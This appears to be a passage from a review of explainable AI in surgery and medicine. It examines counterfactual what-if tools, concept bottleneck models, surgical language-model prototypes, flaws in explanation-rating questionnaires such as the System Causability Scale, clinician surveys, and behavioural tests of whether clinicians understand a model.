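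For a plan to remove 60% of the liver and leave 40%, the model predicts a risk of 12 + 18 = 30%. To see whether a smaller operation would be safer, the surgeon moves the first slider from 60 to 40, and the predicted risk falls to 8 + 18 = 26%. But this patient has 40% of the liver removed and 40% remaining, which is impossible. If the interface also raises the remaining share to 60%, the predicted risk is 8 + 12 = 20%. The first edit therefore showed a reduction of 4 percentage points, while the model predicts a reduction of 10 for a possible patient.

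Even the 20% reflects only associations in past records, so it may mislead as the raw complication rates did in the earlier invented example. Surgeons tend to remove less when the tumour is small, so past patients with small resections may have done well partly because they were less ill.

Existing tools do not always distinguish how the model responds to a change from how the patient would respond. *Assisting clinical diagnosis with interpretable fuzzy probabilistic modelling* describes a tool in which a clinician changes or filters out conditions and immediately sees a new probability of malignancy. The paper calls the results counterfactual statements and suggests that they could help test the effects of interventions. But the probabilities come from a decision tree that the researchers built from past patient records, so by themselves they show only associations.

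Automatic methods have the same problem. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* gives a counterfactual in which a higher age is one of the changes that move a patient from low risk to high risk. A patient cannot become older while everything else stays the same. Another counterfactual lowers the predicted risk by reducing ST-segment depression, a change on the heart tracing that can indicate poor blood supply, but altering the tracing would not open an artery. The paper itself states that counterfactuals should obey causal and feasibility rules.

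Bruckert and colleagues point out that LIME and similar methods ignore the dependence between features when they vary the input, so the explanation may rely on combinations that were rare or absent in the training data. For medical text, they propose changing related words together, by topic. Changing related features together is harder for tissue. Holzinger argues that a pathologist should be able to ask "what if the cells are slightly bigger", but bigger cells would also lie differently against their neighbours, so someone has to decide what else the program should change.

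### Correcting a named feature

A concept-based model first predicts features that a clinician can name, then derives its output from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades osteoarthritis on knee X-rays. Its calculation has two stages:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the X-ray, ĉ is a list of ten predicted features (such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space), and ŷ is the predicted severity. The second stage receives only the ten features, so the image can affect the predicted severity only through them.

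Suppose a radiologist sees that the model has scored bone spurs at 3 and narrowing at 1. In a simplified version where the severity grade is 0.4 × spurs + 0.6 × narrowing, the grade is 1.8. The radiologist recognises that the supposed spur is an image artefact and changes the spur score to 0. The computer keeps the narrowing score at 1, reruns only the second stage, which calculates the grade from the scores, and displays a grade of 0.6.

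The radiologist can infer that the false spur accounted for two thirds of the grade. A correction also helps to locate the error. If it makes the grade right, the model had misrecognised the feature. If all ten features are right and the grade is still wrong, either the second stage is at fault or the list omits something important. The radiologist cannot infer that removing a real bone spur would cure the arthritis. Koh and colleagues state that they study changes to the value inside the model, not to the feature in reality. Their example is swelling, which may help a model predict arthritis without causing it.

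This control over the output seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on X-rays, if at all, but it can reduce it more elsewhere. On the knee images, the best concept-based versions had a typical error of 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network. On photographs of birds, the best concept-based version misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the standard network. Developers also need experts to label the features in the training data, which could take a lot of work for surgical video.

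Correcting a named feature on the display does not always change the diagnosis. Some networks predict the features as a by-product and calculate the diagnosis separately, so a correction has no effect. Others use both the features and the raw image, so the diagnosis can stay wrong because of the image even after the features are corrected. Even in a true bottleneck, where the diagnosis is calculated from the features alone, training both stages together can change what a feature's value represents in order to improve the final prediction. A value labelled "bone spur" may then also contain other information, a problem researchers call concept leakage.

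*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted feature from editing the raw input so that the feature appears or disappears. If a surgeon corrects "artery visible" from yes to no, only the later calculation changes. If the surgeon erases the artery from the picture, the model processes a new image and may predict other features differently too.

In video, the timing of a feature also matters. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) tested a concept-based model on everyday clips. In one clip, the model mislabelled a scooping action as a pretence, and setting "pouring" to zero in only the first time window corrected the label. A surgeon reviewing a recording could use the same control to reject "bleeding" for the few seconds when the model had mistaken irrigation fluid for blood.

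In most tests, researchers have made the corrections themselves. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, simulates a user by replacing predicted features with the true values from the dataset. A real clinician would have to notice the error first, and might change a correct value to a wrong one.

### Surgical prototypes that use language

Since 2025, researchers have built several surgical systems that use language models. Most let the surgeon give commands in ordinary words, which is different from letting the surgeon ask for reasons.

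Seenivasan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Rigid AI*, describe a system that outlines an object when the surgeon asks for it aloud. If the surgeon names an instrument the system has no record of, it announces that it is starting to track and follows points across 16 video frames. It then identifies the instrument as the points that move most and move together. On public surgical video, the outlines of known instruments had an average Dice score of 0.963, where 1 is a perfect overlap, although a second overlap measure was only 0.621. The researchers tested unfamiliar objects in simulated scenes. The system still has difficulty with unfamiliar objects that do not move, which would include much of a patient's anatomy. The surgeon can start or stop tracking but can't ask why the system drew an outline where it did.

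Other systems check whether they have interpreted the surgeon's request correctly. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery*, interpreted unclear requests by combining the camera view with knowledge of what each tool can do. A statistical method flags a command as ambiguous when the system can't narrow it to one interpretation with enough confidence. The system resolved 60% of a set of ambiguous requests from gallbladder operations. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (2025) lets a surgeon at a robotic console call up patient data by voice, and its evaluation used 240 commands. The review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) found four studies that identified communication between people and robots as a challenge. It also describes voice control of a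 camera with feedback to confirm commands.

A few systems produce statements about the operation itself. In *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026), the language model GPT-4o received five consecutive actions from a recording and predicted the next one. The researchers counted how often the surgeon's next action was among the model's first one, two or three guesses, and illustrated its reasoning with two examples. A correct guess shows that the model can anticipate what surgeons usually do, but not that the action was right for the patient or that the model's stated reason was its real one.

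*Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* (2025) describes a system with a more promising structure for questioning. The system first identifies the instrument, the action and the target in a video, then uses a language model to write feedback from them. A surgeon who disagreed with the feedback could check whether the system had mistaken the target, much as with a concept-based model. The researchers scored the feedback with criteria aligned with clinicians' judgement. *SurgNarrator* (2026) also restricts what its system can write. The system retrieves descriptions from a vocabulary of clinical concepts instead of composing them from word fragments, so surgeons can recognise the terms, but it can still choose the wrong term for the scene.

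Surgical robots increasingly work from verbal instructions too. *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026) gave four models instructions in conversational language and ran 50 simulated trials of each task. *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (2026) cites SRT-H, a hierarchical framework for autonomous surgery in which the robot learns movements linked to language. If a robot displayed each verbal step before carrying it out, the surgeon could veto it. But to judge a step such as "clip the duct", the surgeon would also need to know which structure the robot had identified as the duct, and on what evidence.

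### What these designs require, and when a surgical team can provide it

These designs share four requirements. The clinician must be able to choose between seeing a single reason and the full chain. The answer must arrive while it can still affect the decision. It must refer to things clinicians recognise, and a what-if control must have enough medical knowledge built in to reject hypothetical patients who could not exist. The clinician must also be able to record a disagreement, or the same error will recur with the next patient.

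| Requirement | During an operation | Before or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Detail on demand | One reason or named feature, by voice or pedal | Full drill-down, similar cases, comparison of several edits |
| An answer in time | Recalculation after one correction | Retraining and testing |
| Links to clinical knowledge | Terms and limits that the team agreed beforehand | Definitions, causal evidence, checks for impossible cases |
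| Recorded disagreement | A quick mark on the recording | The reason, the correction and what to do about it |

During surgery, the main obstacle is often the surgeon's attention rather than computing speed. The second stage of Koh and colleagues' knee model is a small network that a computer can rerun almost instantly. Seenivasan and colleagues' system needs 16 frames to find a new instrument, or about 0.6 seconds at 25 frames a second, plus the time to recognise the speech. A surgeon with both hands occupied can reject an outline or correct one feature, but can't compare ten versions of a patient's data. Holzinger therefore asks that displays suit human perception, the user's prior knowledge and the workflow.

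A record of disagreement should keep the output separate from the reason. In the mutual explanations framework, a clinician can accept a stage and still correct the explanation for it. A system that recorded only "accepted" would lose the correction, and engineers would count a correct answer based on surgical ink as a success. During an operation, the surgeon can mark the moment with one press or spoken word and add the reason at the debriefing.

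The team should not retrain the model during an operation, even if the computer could do it quickly enough. A correction that fixes one case may make others worse, and the surgeon would be relying on an untested model.

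## Questionnaires and surveys: how clinicians rate explanations

Questionnaires are the quickest way to find out what clinicians think of an explanation. The group that proposed causability wrote a ten-item questionnaire, the System Causability Scale (SCS). Another group, which studies explanations of AI more generally, wrote the Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS). Three surveys published in 2026 also collected ratings from surgeons and other physicians. Ratings can show which display clinicians prefer, but they are much weaker evidence of what clinicians have understood, because people can feel sure of an explanation they have misread.

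### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger and colleagues adapted the SCS from the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke created in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation. In the SUS, users rate ten statements about a product, for example that it was easy to use or unnecessarily complex, on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The SCS uses the same format, but its ten statements are about explanations. It is meant to determine quickly whether an explanation, or the interface that delivers it, is suitable for its intended use.

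The table paraphrases the ten statements. The last column gives the ratings from the only worked example in the original paper, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| | Statement, in paraphrase | One physician's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data covered all the relevant known causes in enough detail | 3 |
| 2 | The explanations made sense to me in my own work | 5 |
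| 3 | I could ask for more or less detail | 5 |
| 4 | I understood the explanations without help | 5 |
| 5 | The explanations helped me understand cause and effect | 5 |
| 6 | I could combine the explanations with what I already know | 3 |
| 7 | The explanations did not contradict one another | 5 |
| 8 | Most people would quickly learn to understand them | 3 |
| 9 | I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
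| 10 | The explanations reached me promptly and efficiently | 5 |

To score the scale, one adds the ten ratings and divides by 50:

SCS = (sum of the ten ratings) / 50

Scores range from 0.20 to 1. A user who strongly disagrees with all ten items rates each one 1, which gives 10/50 = 0.20, and a user who is neutral throughout scores 0.60.

*APOLLO* (2024), which presents a tool that explains why an email looks like a phishing attempt, gives the range of the SCS as 0 to 1, although the lowest possible score is 0.2. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) makes the same mistake. Almost all the experts' overall scores in that study were 0.68 or slightly below, a value the paper calls average. The figure of 68 comes from the SUS, which runs from 0 to 100 and has decades of results. The equivalent point on the SCS, 68% of the way from the lowest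 score to the highest, would be 0.74, and Holzinger and colleagues don't give an average for their scale.

The wording of the SCS also inflates its scores compared with the SUS. The SUS alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, so someone who ticks "agree" ten times without reading scores 50 out of 100. On the SCS, agreement is always favourable, so the same person would score 0.80.

A larger problem is that only statements 1 and 5 mention causes. A surgeon who strongly disagreed with both and strongly agreed with the other eight would give a score of 42/50 = 0.84, so an explanation could score high on causability even though its reader reports that it didn't help with causality. The scale also has no separate questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, the three levels at which the group had originally wanted to measure understanding. It seems to measure mainly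 how easy an explanation is to use, which is useful but not what the name suggests.

### One physician and the Framingham risk tool

The ratings in the table come from a physician at the Ottawa Hospital, who applied the scale to the Framingham Risk Tool. This tool estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from sex, age, smoking, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure. The ten ratings add up to 43, so the score is 43/50 = 0.86.

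Holzinger and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it can serve only as one. With a single rater, we can't tell whether the score of 0.86 reflects the tool or the physician. The example also has no second tool for comparison, and the Framingham tool is a short, familiar calculation rather than an opaque network.

The score also depends on how the physician read the statements. The paper's table of ratings shortens statement 4 to "Need teacher/support" and statement 9 to "Needs references", which reverses their meaning. The physician presumably rated the full statements. If the physician rated the short labels instead, the ratings of 5 and 4 would count as 1 and 2, and the score would fall from 0.86 to 0.74. Wording a statement with "did not" makes this kind of mistake more likely, because a user who needed help has to disagree with a negative.

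The physician gave a 5 for understanding cause and effect, but such a rating needs checking because it doesn't distinguish what the explanation taught from what the physician already knew. For example, Framingham point tables typically give a patient on blood pressure treatment more points than an untreated patient with the same blood pressure. Someone who read this causally would conclude that stopping treatment lowers the risk. The physician almost certainly knew from medical training that this is wrong.

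### The Italian version and other variants

Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the SCS and asked experts to judge its items. Two bilingual experts translated it independently, and Attanasio and Mortezapour reconciled the two versions. Another expert, who had not seen the original, translated the result back into English, and the scale's main developer checked it.

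Fifteen experts then classed each item as necessary, useful but not necessary, or not necessary. From their answers the authors calculated a content validity ratio:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and n is the number who called the item necessary. The ratio is 1 if all of them did, 0 if exactly half did and −1 if none did. An item needed a ratio of at least 0.49 to be kept. Item 8, on whether most people would learn quickly, scored 0.08 and was removed. Removing it seems reasonable, since a specialist has little basis for judging how quickly most people would learn something.

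Among the nine items they kept, the one about understanding causality had the lowest ratio, 0.55. A panel of 15 experts can't produce this value. The ratio is 0.47 if 11 of them call an item necessary, which is too low to keep it, and 0.60 if 12 do, which is enough. Missing answers or a calculation error might explain the figure. If it is roughly right, the experts came close to removing the item most directly related to what the scale is meant to measure.

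Finally, five students thought aloud while answering the questionnaire, which led to only minor changes. These steps suggest that Italian readers can understand the items and that experts consider most of them relevant.

Attanasio and Mortezapour report no reliability coefficient for the SCS, advise caution, and leave the question of its reliability to later studies. A reliable questionnaire gives similar results when the same person rates the same explanation twice, and its items are consistent with one another. The original SCS paper has no reliability data for the scale either. The two coefficients it quotes, 0.91 and 0.70, are for parts of the SUS.

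The Italian version has nine items, so its score is the sum of the ratings divided by 45. The lowest possible score is still 0.20, but scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. For example, without item 8, the Ottawa physician's ratings would give 40/45 = 0.89 instead of 0.86.

The evaluation of *EviGen* (2026), a system that generates written clinical rationales, changed the scale more. Clinical reviewers answered only items 2, 4, 6 and 8, mixed with items from other questionnaires. Their mean ratings on these four ranged from 2.86 to 4.43 across three kinds of output. The four include the item that the Italian experts rejected but neither of the items about causes. Readers who see "SCS" in a results table therefore need to check which items the researchers used before concluding anything about causability.

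The scale may be more useful as a starting point for interviews. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, domain experts filled in an adapted SCS after each round of working with a software agent, and the researchers used the answers to choose detailed follow-up questions. A low consistency rating from a handful of people is weak evidence on its own, but an interviewer can ask which two explanations conflicted.

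### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The ESS comes from general work on explaining AI systems, not from medicine. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) distinguishes the goodness of an explanation from a user's satisfaction with it. Researchers judge goodness with a checklist, and in a proper experiment they would not be the ones who built the system. Users judge their own satisfaction after seeing the explanation in context, and the paper defines satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system.

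Users who feel they understand a system may be wrong. The items come from a review of psychological research, which pointed to seven attributes: understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. Causality is not on the list, so a clinician could rate an explanation of the melanoma model from the earlier example highly on all seven while believing that the features it names cause the disease.

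Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues later published the scales in a journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). They based their methods on existing research and their own psychometric evaluations, which gives the ESS a firmer basis than the SCS. They also treat a user's mental model (what the user believes about how the system works) as something to assess separately. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), this usually takes questions tailored to the situation, such as asking users why the system might fail.

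According to the same work, an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only where this is justified. This makes ESS scores harder to interpret. If a system outlines a carotid artery in the wrong place, a good explanation should leave the surgeon dissatisfied with the outline, but the surgeon might also give the explanation a low score.

### Five displays on one pituitary image

The most relevant survey for surgery is by researchers who work on the pituitary outlining system. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five ways of explaining the system's outlines. All had at least a year's experience of endoscopic pituitary surgery, and 32 were consultants or attending surgeons. They came from 12 countries, though 33 practised in the UK or the USA. About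 70% used AI at least once a month, and the researchers offered respondents collaborative authorship, so the sample may have been more interested in AI than neurosurgeons in general.

Every respondent saw the same still image from an operation, with outlines of the anatomy and one of these displays at a time, in random order:

- A certainty map coloured each structure by how sure the model was of each part, from dark blue (sure) to yellow-green (unsure).
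- A certainty score gave one percentage for each structure.
- A saliency map coloured the regions that the model supposedly relied on most.
- A scene similarity score gave one percentage for how closely the whole image resembled the model's training images.
- A nearest neighbours display showed the two most similar training images, with their similarity scores.

The researchers mocked up all of these displays without using a model. They drew the colours in an image editor, added the numbers in PowerPoint and chose values that looked plausible. They used mock-ups because they wanted opinions on each concept, and respondents read a short text about what each display was for. But the results can't show how surgeons would react to real certainty maps, which might be noisier or show high certainty in the wrong places.

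After each display, the surgeons completed a modified ESS with five items, the researchers having dropped two as redundant or inapplicable. At the end, the surgeons saw all five displays next to the plain outlines and ranked the six options. The table gives the mean ratings out of 5. Its last row gives p-values for the difference in rank between each display and the plain outlines. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if surgeons had no real preference.

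| | Certainty map | Certainty score | Scene similarity | Nearest neighbours | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is satisfying | 4.32 | 4.13 | 3.96 | 3.70 | 3.91 |
| Shows how accurate the prediction is | 4.32 | 4.38 | 4.11 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| Has enough detail | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.74 | 3.64 |
| Lets me understand how the AI works | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.83 | 3.62 |
| Is useful for my goals | 3.96 | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.49 | 3.38 |
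| **Mean** | **4.18** | **4.08** | **3.80** | **3.68** | **3.62** |
| Ranked above plain outlines? | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.006) | No (p = 1.000) | Not clearly (p = 0.071) |

Surgeons rated the certainty map and the certainty score significantly higher than the other three displays, with no significant difference between the two. The rankings gave the same order, except that nearest neighbours came last and the saliency map second last.

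The surgeons did not rank the saliency map or nearest neighbours significantly above having no explanation, although both had mean ratings above the neutral score of 3 (3.62 and 3.68). A questionnaire that asks only for ratings of an explanation, without including "no explanation" as an option, can make a useless display look moderately good.

The surgeons also agreed with one another less than the averages suggest. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among raters, was 0.17 for the ratings and 0.31 for the rankings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone puts the options in the same order). Several respondents wanted to switch between the map and the score or combine them.

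### Why the surgeons preferred certainty

In their comments, surgeons valued the certainty map because it showed which part of a boundary was doubtful, so they could decide to check it with other tools, such as a Doppler probe. Some also liked it for teaching. Others found it cluttered and didn't want a coloured map over their view during a live operation.

The surgeons liked the certainty score for its speed but didn't know what to do with it. One asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to accept a score of 80% if the other structures scored in the 60s, but to reject it if they scored in the 90s. This is an anchoring effect, in which the other scores influence a judgement that should depend on the risk to the patient. Some surgeons also disliked looking away from the operating view to read the figures.

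The comments on the other displays were more critical. A single similarity score for the whole scene does not show how similar the carotid is, and an image that the model scores as similar may differ in a small way that matters greatly to a surgeon. Respondents found three images at once confusing, though they saw some use for the nearest neighbours display in teaching trainees about anatomical variation.

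Surgeons complained that the saliency map showed which areas the model relied on but not its level of confidence. One objected that the map highlighted mainly obvious borders and too little of the transitional areas, which are the most dangerous. The researchers had drawn the map themselves rather than generating it from a real model, so the comment only shows how surgeons might use such a map to find serious faults in one.

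These preferences make sense given the two meanings of "why" discussed earlier. The surgeons mostly wanted help deciding whether to believe the outline, not an account of how the model produced it or of causes within the patient. A certainty map meets that need well if the certainty is well founded, but it does very little for causal understanding.

Two of the ratings suggest that some surgeons misunderstood what they saw. The certainty score received its highest rating, 4.38, for showing how accurate the prediction is, but such a score does not measure accuracy. Khan and colleagues explain that it indicates how ambiguous the scene is to the model, not how familiar. A model could therefore produce a high certainty score for anatomy unlike anything in its training data.

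Surgeons also rated the certainty map highest for helping them understand how the AI works, and the saliency map lowest. If they had judged this item on its content, one would expect the opposite. A saliency map is supposed to show which regions the model used, while a certainty map shows where the model is uncertain but not how it finds a carotid. The ratings more likely reflect a halo effect, in which people who like a display rate it highly on everything.

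The questionnaire's internal consistency fits this reading. Khan and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 to 0.92 for the five items. Alpha is high when people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly. For k items with similar spread and an average correlation r between pairs, it is approximately

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With five items, an alpha of 0.88 corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.6, and 0.92 to about 0.7. This justifies combining the items into one mean, as the researchers did, but it also means the surgeons barely distinguished between understanding, accuracy and usefulness. Outside medicine, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) similarly found that ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust all rose with overall satisfaction.

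### What surgeons want from AI during an operation

Surgeons may want an explanation for some outputs much more than for others, so it helps to know which outputs they want at all. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons about which outputs they want. They recruited the first respondents at a course on oesophageal and stomach surgery in Utrecht and asked them to pass the survey on to their teams. Respondents worked in 19 countries, mostly in South America and Europe, and 32 were consultants.

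The survey showed pairs of still images from robot-assisted oesophageal operations, one plain and one with an AI overlay. Respondents rated how useful each of five functions would be as part of an assistance system:

| Function | Mean usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Recognising anatomy | 4.57 |
| Detecting structures at risk | 4.45 |
| Assistance from a vision–language model | 3.94 |
| Guidance on decisions | 3.51 |
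| Recognising the current step | 3.36 |

Surgeons rated the first two functions significantly higher than the other three. They can compare the output of those two directly with the tissue on the screen. Guidance on a decision is harder to check and would need a fuller explanation, and surgeons rated it much lower. Badaloni and colleagues did not ask about explanations, so the ratings don't show whether surgeons distrust advice they can't verify. The surgeons may have felt that they need less help with decisions than with anatomy.

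About 79% of respondents had never used AI during an operation, and 83% rated their knowledge of surgical AI as average or lower. Even so, 75.5% said they would be confident relying on clinically validated tools. This suggests that many surgeons would begin with fairly high trust, but it doesn't show over-reliance, because the question specified validated tools. The researchers had not validated their questionnaire, and they point out that surgeons may respond differently to these functions in a live procedure.

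Badaloni and colleagues attribute the low use of AI to limited availability and poor integration rather than lack of interest. The high ratings are consistent with this, but the survey probably missed the least interested people, because its respondents were attending a course on new techniques or were recruited by colleagues who were.

### Ratings alongside false diagnoses

Neither of these surveys checked whether surgeons would accept a wrong output. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), a survey on chest X-rays rather than surgery, did check whether participants would accept one. Wagner and Schlippe recruited 33 people whom they describe as physicians, although 15% were medical students. Only 12% specialised in surgery. The participants rated eight kinds of explanation, and an AI diagnosis with no explanation, for understandability,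 completeness, speed and practical applicability.

The table shows mean ratings out of 5 for five of the nine options. A bounding box is a rectangle around the suspected disease, and a report is a short text in the style radiologists use.

| | Understandable | Complete | Fast | Applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
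| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The box with a report did best on all four measures. Participants rated the heatmap lower than no explanation on every measure except completeness, and thought it would slow them down. Together with the neurosurgeons' rankings, this is fairly consistent evidence that clinicians don't much like heatmaps of a network's attention, at least in the form researchers have shown them.

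However, the preferred combination of a box and a report hardly explains the network. It describes what is supposedly wrong with the patient and where, in a format that physicians already know. This makes the diagnosis easier to check against the image, but it doesn't show what the network based the diagnosis on. Some of the combinations were also mock-ups. For example, Wagner and Schlippe represented the box with a report by adding a report to an existing image, and they found no published system that combined a box with a chatbot.

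For each method, participants saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Wagner and Schlippe report that 50% trusted false AI diagnoses across all methods. Their wording leaves it unclear whether half of the participants did so or whether participants accepted half of the false diagnoses, but either would be worrying. Even with the top-rated combination, 32% of participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

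A high rating offers little protection against error. The participants found the box with a report the most understandable and complete of the options, yet about half of their diagnoses with it were still at least partly wrong. In the same survey, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but wanting an explanation evidently doesn't mean being able to use it to catch an error. The survey can't show that the explanations caused the errors. The paper reports no results for the same participants reading the same X-rays without AI, so some of the mistakes might have happened anyway.

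### Averages of ordered answers

All these results are averages of ratings that have an order but no fixed spacing. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of the SCS, that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not be the same size as the step from "neutral" to "agree". Adding up the ratings treats all steps as equal.

The number assigned to each answer can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose four surgeons rate two displays. All four agree that display A is useful, which counts as 4, so its mean is 4.0. Three strongly agree that display B is useful and one disagrees, so its ratings are 5, 5, 5 and 2, with a mean of 4.25. If "disagree" counts as 0 instead of 2, because a display that misleads one surgeon in four is dangerous near a carotid, the same answers give B a mean of 3.75, and A scores higher.

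Percentage differences are even less dependable. Wagner and Schlippe report that the bounding box scored 43% higher than the heatmap for completeness, with means of 2.91 and 2.03. If they had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the means would have been 1.91 and 1.03, a difference of 85%.

Statistical tests that use the order of the answers avoid part of this problem. Khan and colleagues used one, the Friedman test, to compare the displays, as did Badaloni and colleagues for the five functions. The neurosurgeons' final ranking is safer still, because they stated directly which option they preferred. The finding that surgeons preferred certainty displays to plain outlines is therefore more reliable than any particular gap between two mean scores.

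### Satisfied readers who misunderstand

The main problem is that none of these surveys tested comprehension, and better statistics would not solve it. Khan and colleagues warn that their respondents may have found a display satisfying even though their understanding of it was fragmentary or flawed. The high accuracy rating for the certainty score suggests this is a real possibility.

Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, describe three levels for evaluating an explanation: users' satisfaction with it, their comprehension of it, and how well the human and machine perform together. They cite an argument that neither subjective ratings nor tests of users' mental models predict team performance well, so researchers who care about performance should measure it directly. If correct, this argument counts against relying on the SCS or the ESS to decide whether an explanation makes surgery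 safer. It also implies that objective tests of comprehension, though clearly better than ratings, aren't enough on their own.

Ratings are still useful in design. Surgeons probably won't use a display they find cluttered or slow, however faithful it is, and a survey can reveal this before anyone builds the system. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* offers a broader framework, with 14 items on an explanation's purpose and its clinical, decision and model attributes. Researchers could also learn more from the existing questionnaires by adding one factual question to each rating. For instance, after a surgeon agrees that "Sella: 92%" shows how accurate the outline is, researchers could ask whether 92 out of 100 such outlines would be correct, a claim that nothing in the displays supports.

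## Behavioural tests of a clinician's causal understanding

Researchers can test clinicians' understanding by asking them questions with right answers about the machine. For example, a surgeon who understands a risk model should be able to predict its output for a new patient. *Metrics for Explainable AI* raised the basic problem in 2018 of how to tell whether a user has reached a practical understanding of an explainable AI system. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, recommend measuring both how well users think they understand a system and how well they actually do. Users who overestimate their understanding may rely on the system too much, and those who underestimate it may use it too little.

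They also distinguish shallow understanding, like a driver's knowledge of how to operate a car, from deep understanding, like a mechanic's knowledge of how it works inside. Surgeons mostly need shallow understanding, including a good idea of when the machine will fail. Four tasks can test for this understanding.

| Task | Source of the right answer | Score | Score without any understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
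| Predict the output for a new case | Running the model on that case | Share correct | 50%, with two equally common outputs |
| Predict the effect of changing one input | Rerunning the model on the edited case | Share of directions correct, or error in the amount | One third, if "higher", "lower" and "unchanged" are equally common |
| Name the factors behind an output | The model's own rules or weights | Error in the factors or weights | The error from ticking nothing, or from giving every factor equal weight |
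| Spot reliance on the wrong thing | A flaw that researchers planted or confirmed | Average of the share of flawed cases caught and the share of sound cases passed | 50% |

Clinicians also draw on their own medical knowledge, so researchers need to test them both before and after they see the explanation, or compare them with similar clinicians who never see it.

### Predicting the output for a new case

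Suppose a model labels planned operations as high or low risk. A clinician studies some explained examples, then predicts the model's labels for 12 new patients, six with each label, without explanations. Someone guessing would get six right on average, nine or more right about 7% of the time, and ten or more about 2% of the time, so one clinician would need about ten correct answers to be convincing.

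The mix of cases also affects the score. If the model labels 80% of patients as low risk and the test keeps that proportion, a clinician who always answers "low" scores 80%.

A clinician may also predict an accurate model's output well just by diagnosing the patient. If the model is right 90% of the time, a skilled clinician who ignores the explanation will still usually match it. The test therefore needs plenty of cases in which the model is wrong, which are also the cases in which a surgeon most needs to anticipate its output.

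Scoring each prediction as right or wrong loses information when there are many possible outputs. Koujalgi and Anderson (2024) proposed three mathematical ways to measure how wrong a prediction is, and applied them to a laboratory study, outside medicine, in which 86 participants predicted which of 36 actions a system would take. Under right-or-wrong scoring, someone who regularly came close could look little better than a random guesser, who would be right only 2.8% of the time. This kind of scoring suits surgical video even less. If a surgeon draws where they expect the pituitary system to outline the sella, the overlap between the two outlines is a better score.

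### Predicting the effect of one change

In a what-if task, the clinician sees a case with the model's output and says what the model would do if one input changed, for example if the patient were 75 instead of 60. Researchers can also ask how much the output would change. If the predicted risk would rise from 20% to 32% and the clinician says 26%, the error is 6 percentage points. Someone who always answers "no change" would be off by 12 points in this case. As with what-if controls, the edited case should describe a patient who could exist.

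In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used both kinds of prediction task to compare explanation methods on non-clinical material. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model's output on tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped with the what-if task. They did not find that users' ratings predicted how much an explanation helped. This is a reason to doubt that a high score on the SCS or the ESS shows understanding, although clinicians might judge medical explanations better than other people judge explanations in general.

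### Naming the factors behind an output

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, tested whether people could name the features a model used. Their participants were 49 people whom they recruited online, not clinicians, and more than 80% were aged 30 or under. The models were small decision trees that predicted a high or low risk of coronary heart disease. Participants ticked the patient features that they thought mattered to the model, read an explanation, and ticked again. The researchers then calculated an "error in understanding":

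error = (features wrongly ticked + features wrongly left out) / all features

Zero is a perfect score. Some explanations contained only the rule that applied to the patient, and others listed all the tree's rules for high risk. Another listed influential features using SHAP, a method that assigns each feature a share of the output. The ratings below, from 0 to 1, show how strongly participants agreed that they understood how the model would behave for another patient.

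| Explanation | Rated understanding | Error in understanding |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| One rule, smaller tree | 0.71 | 0.07 |
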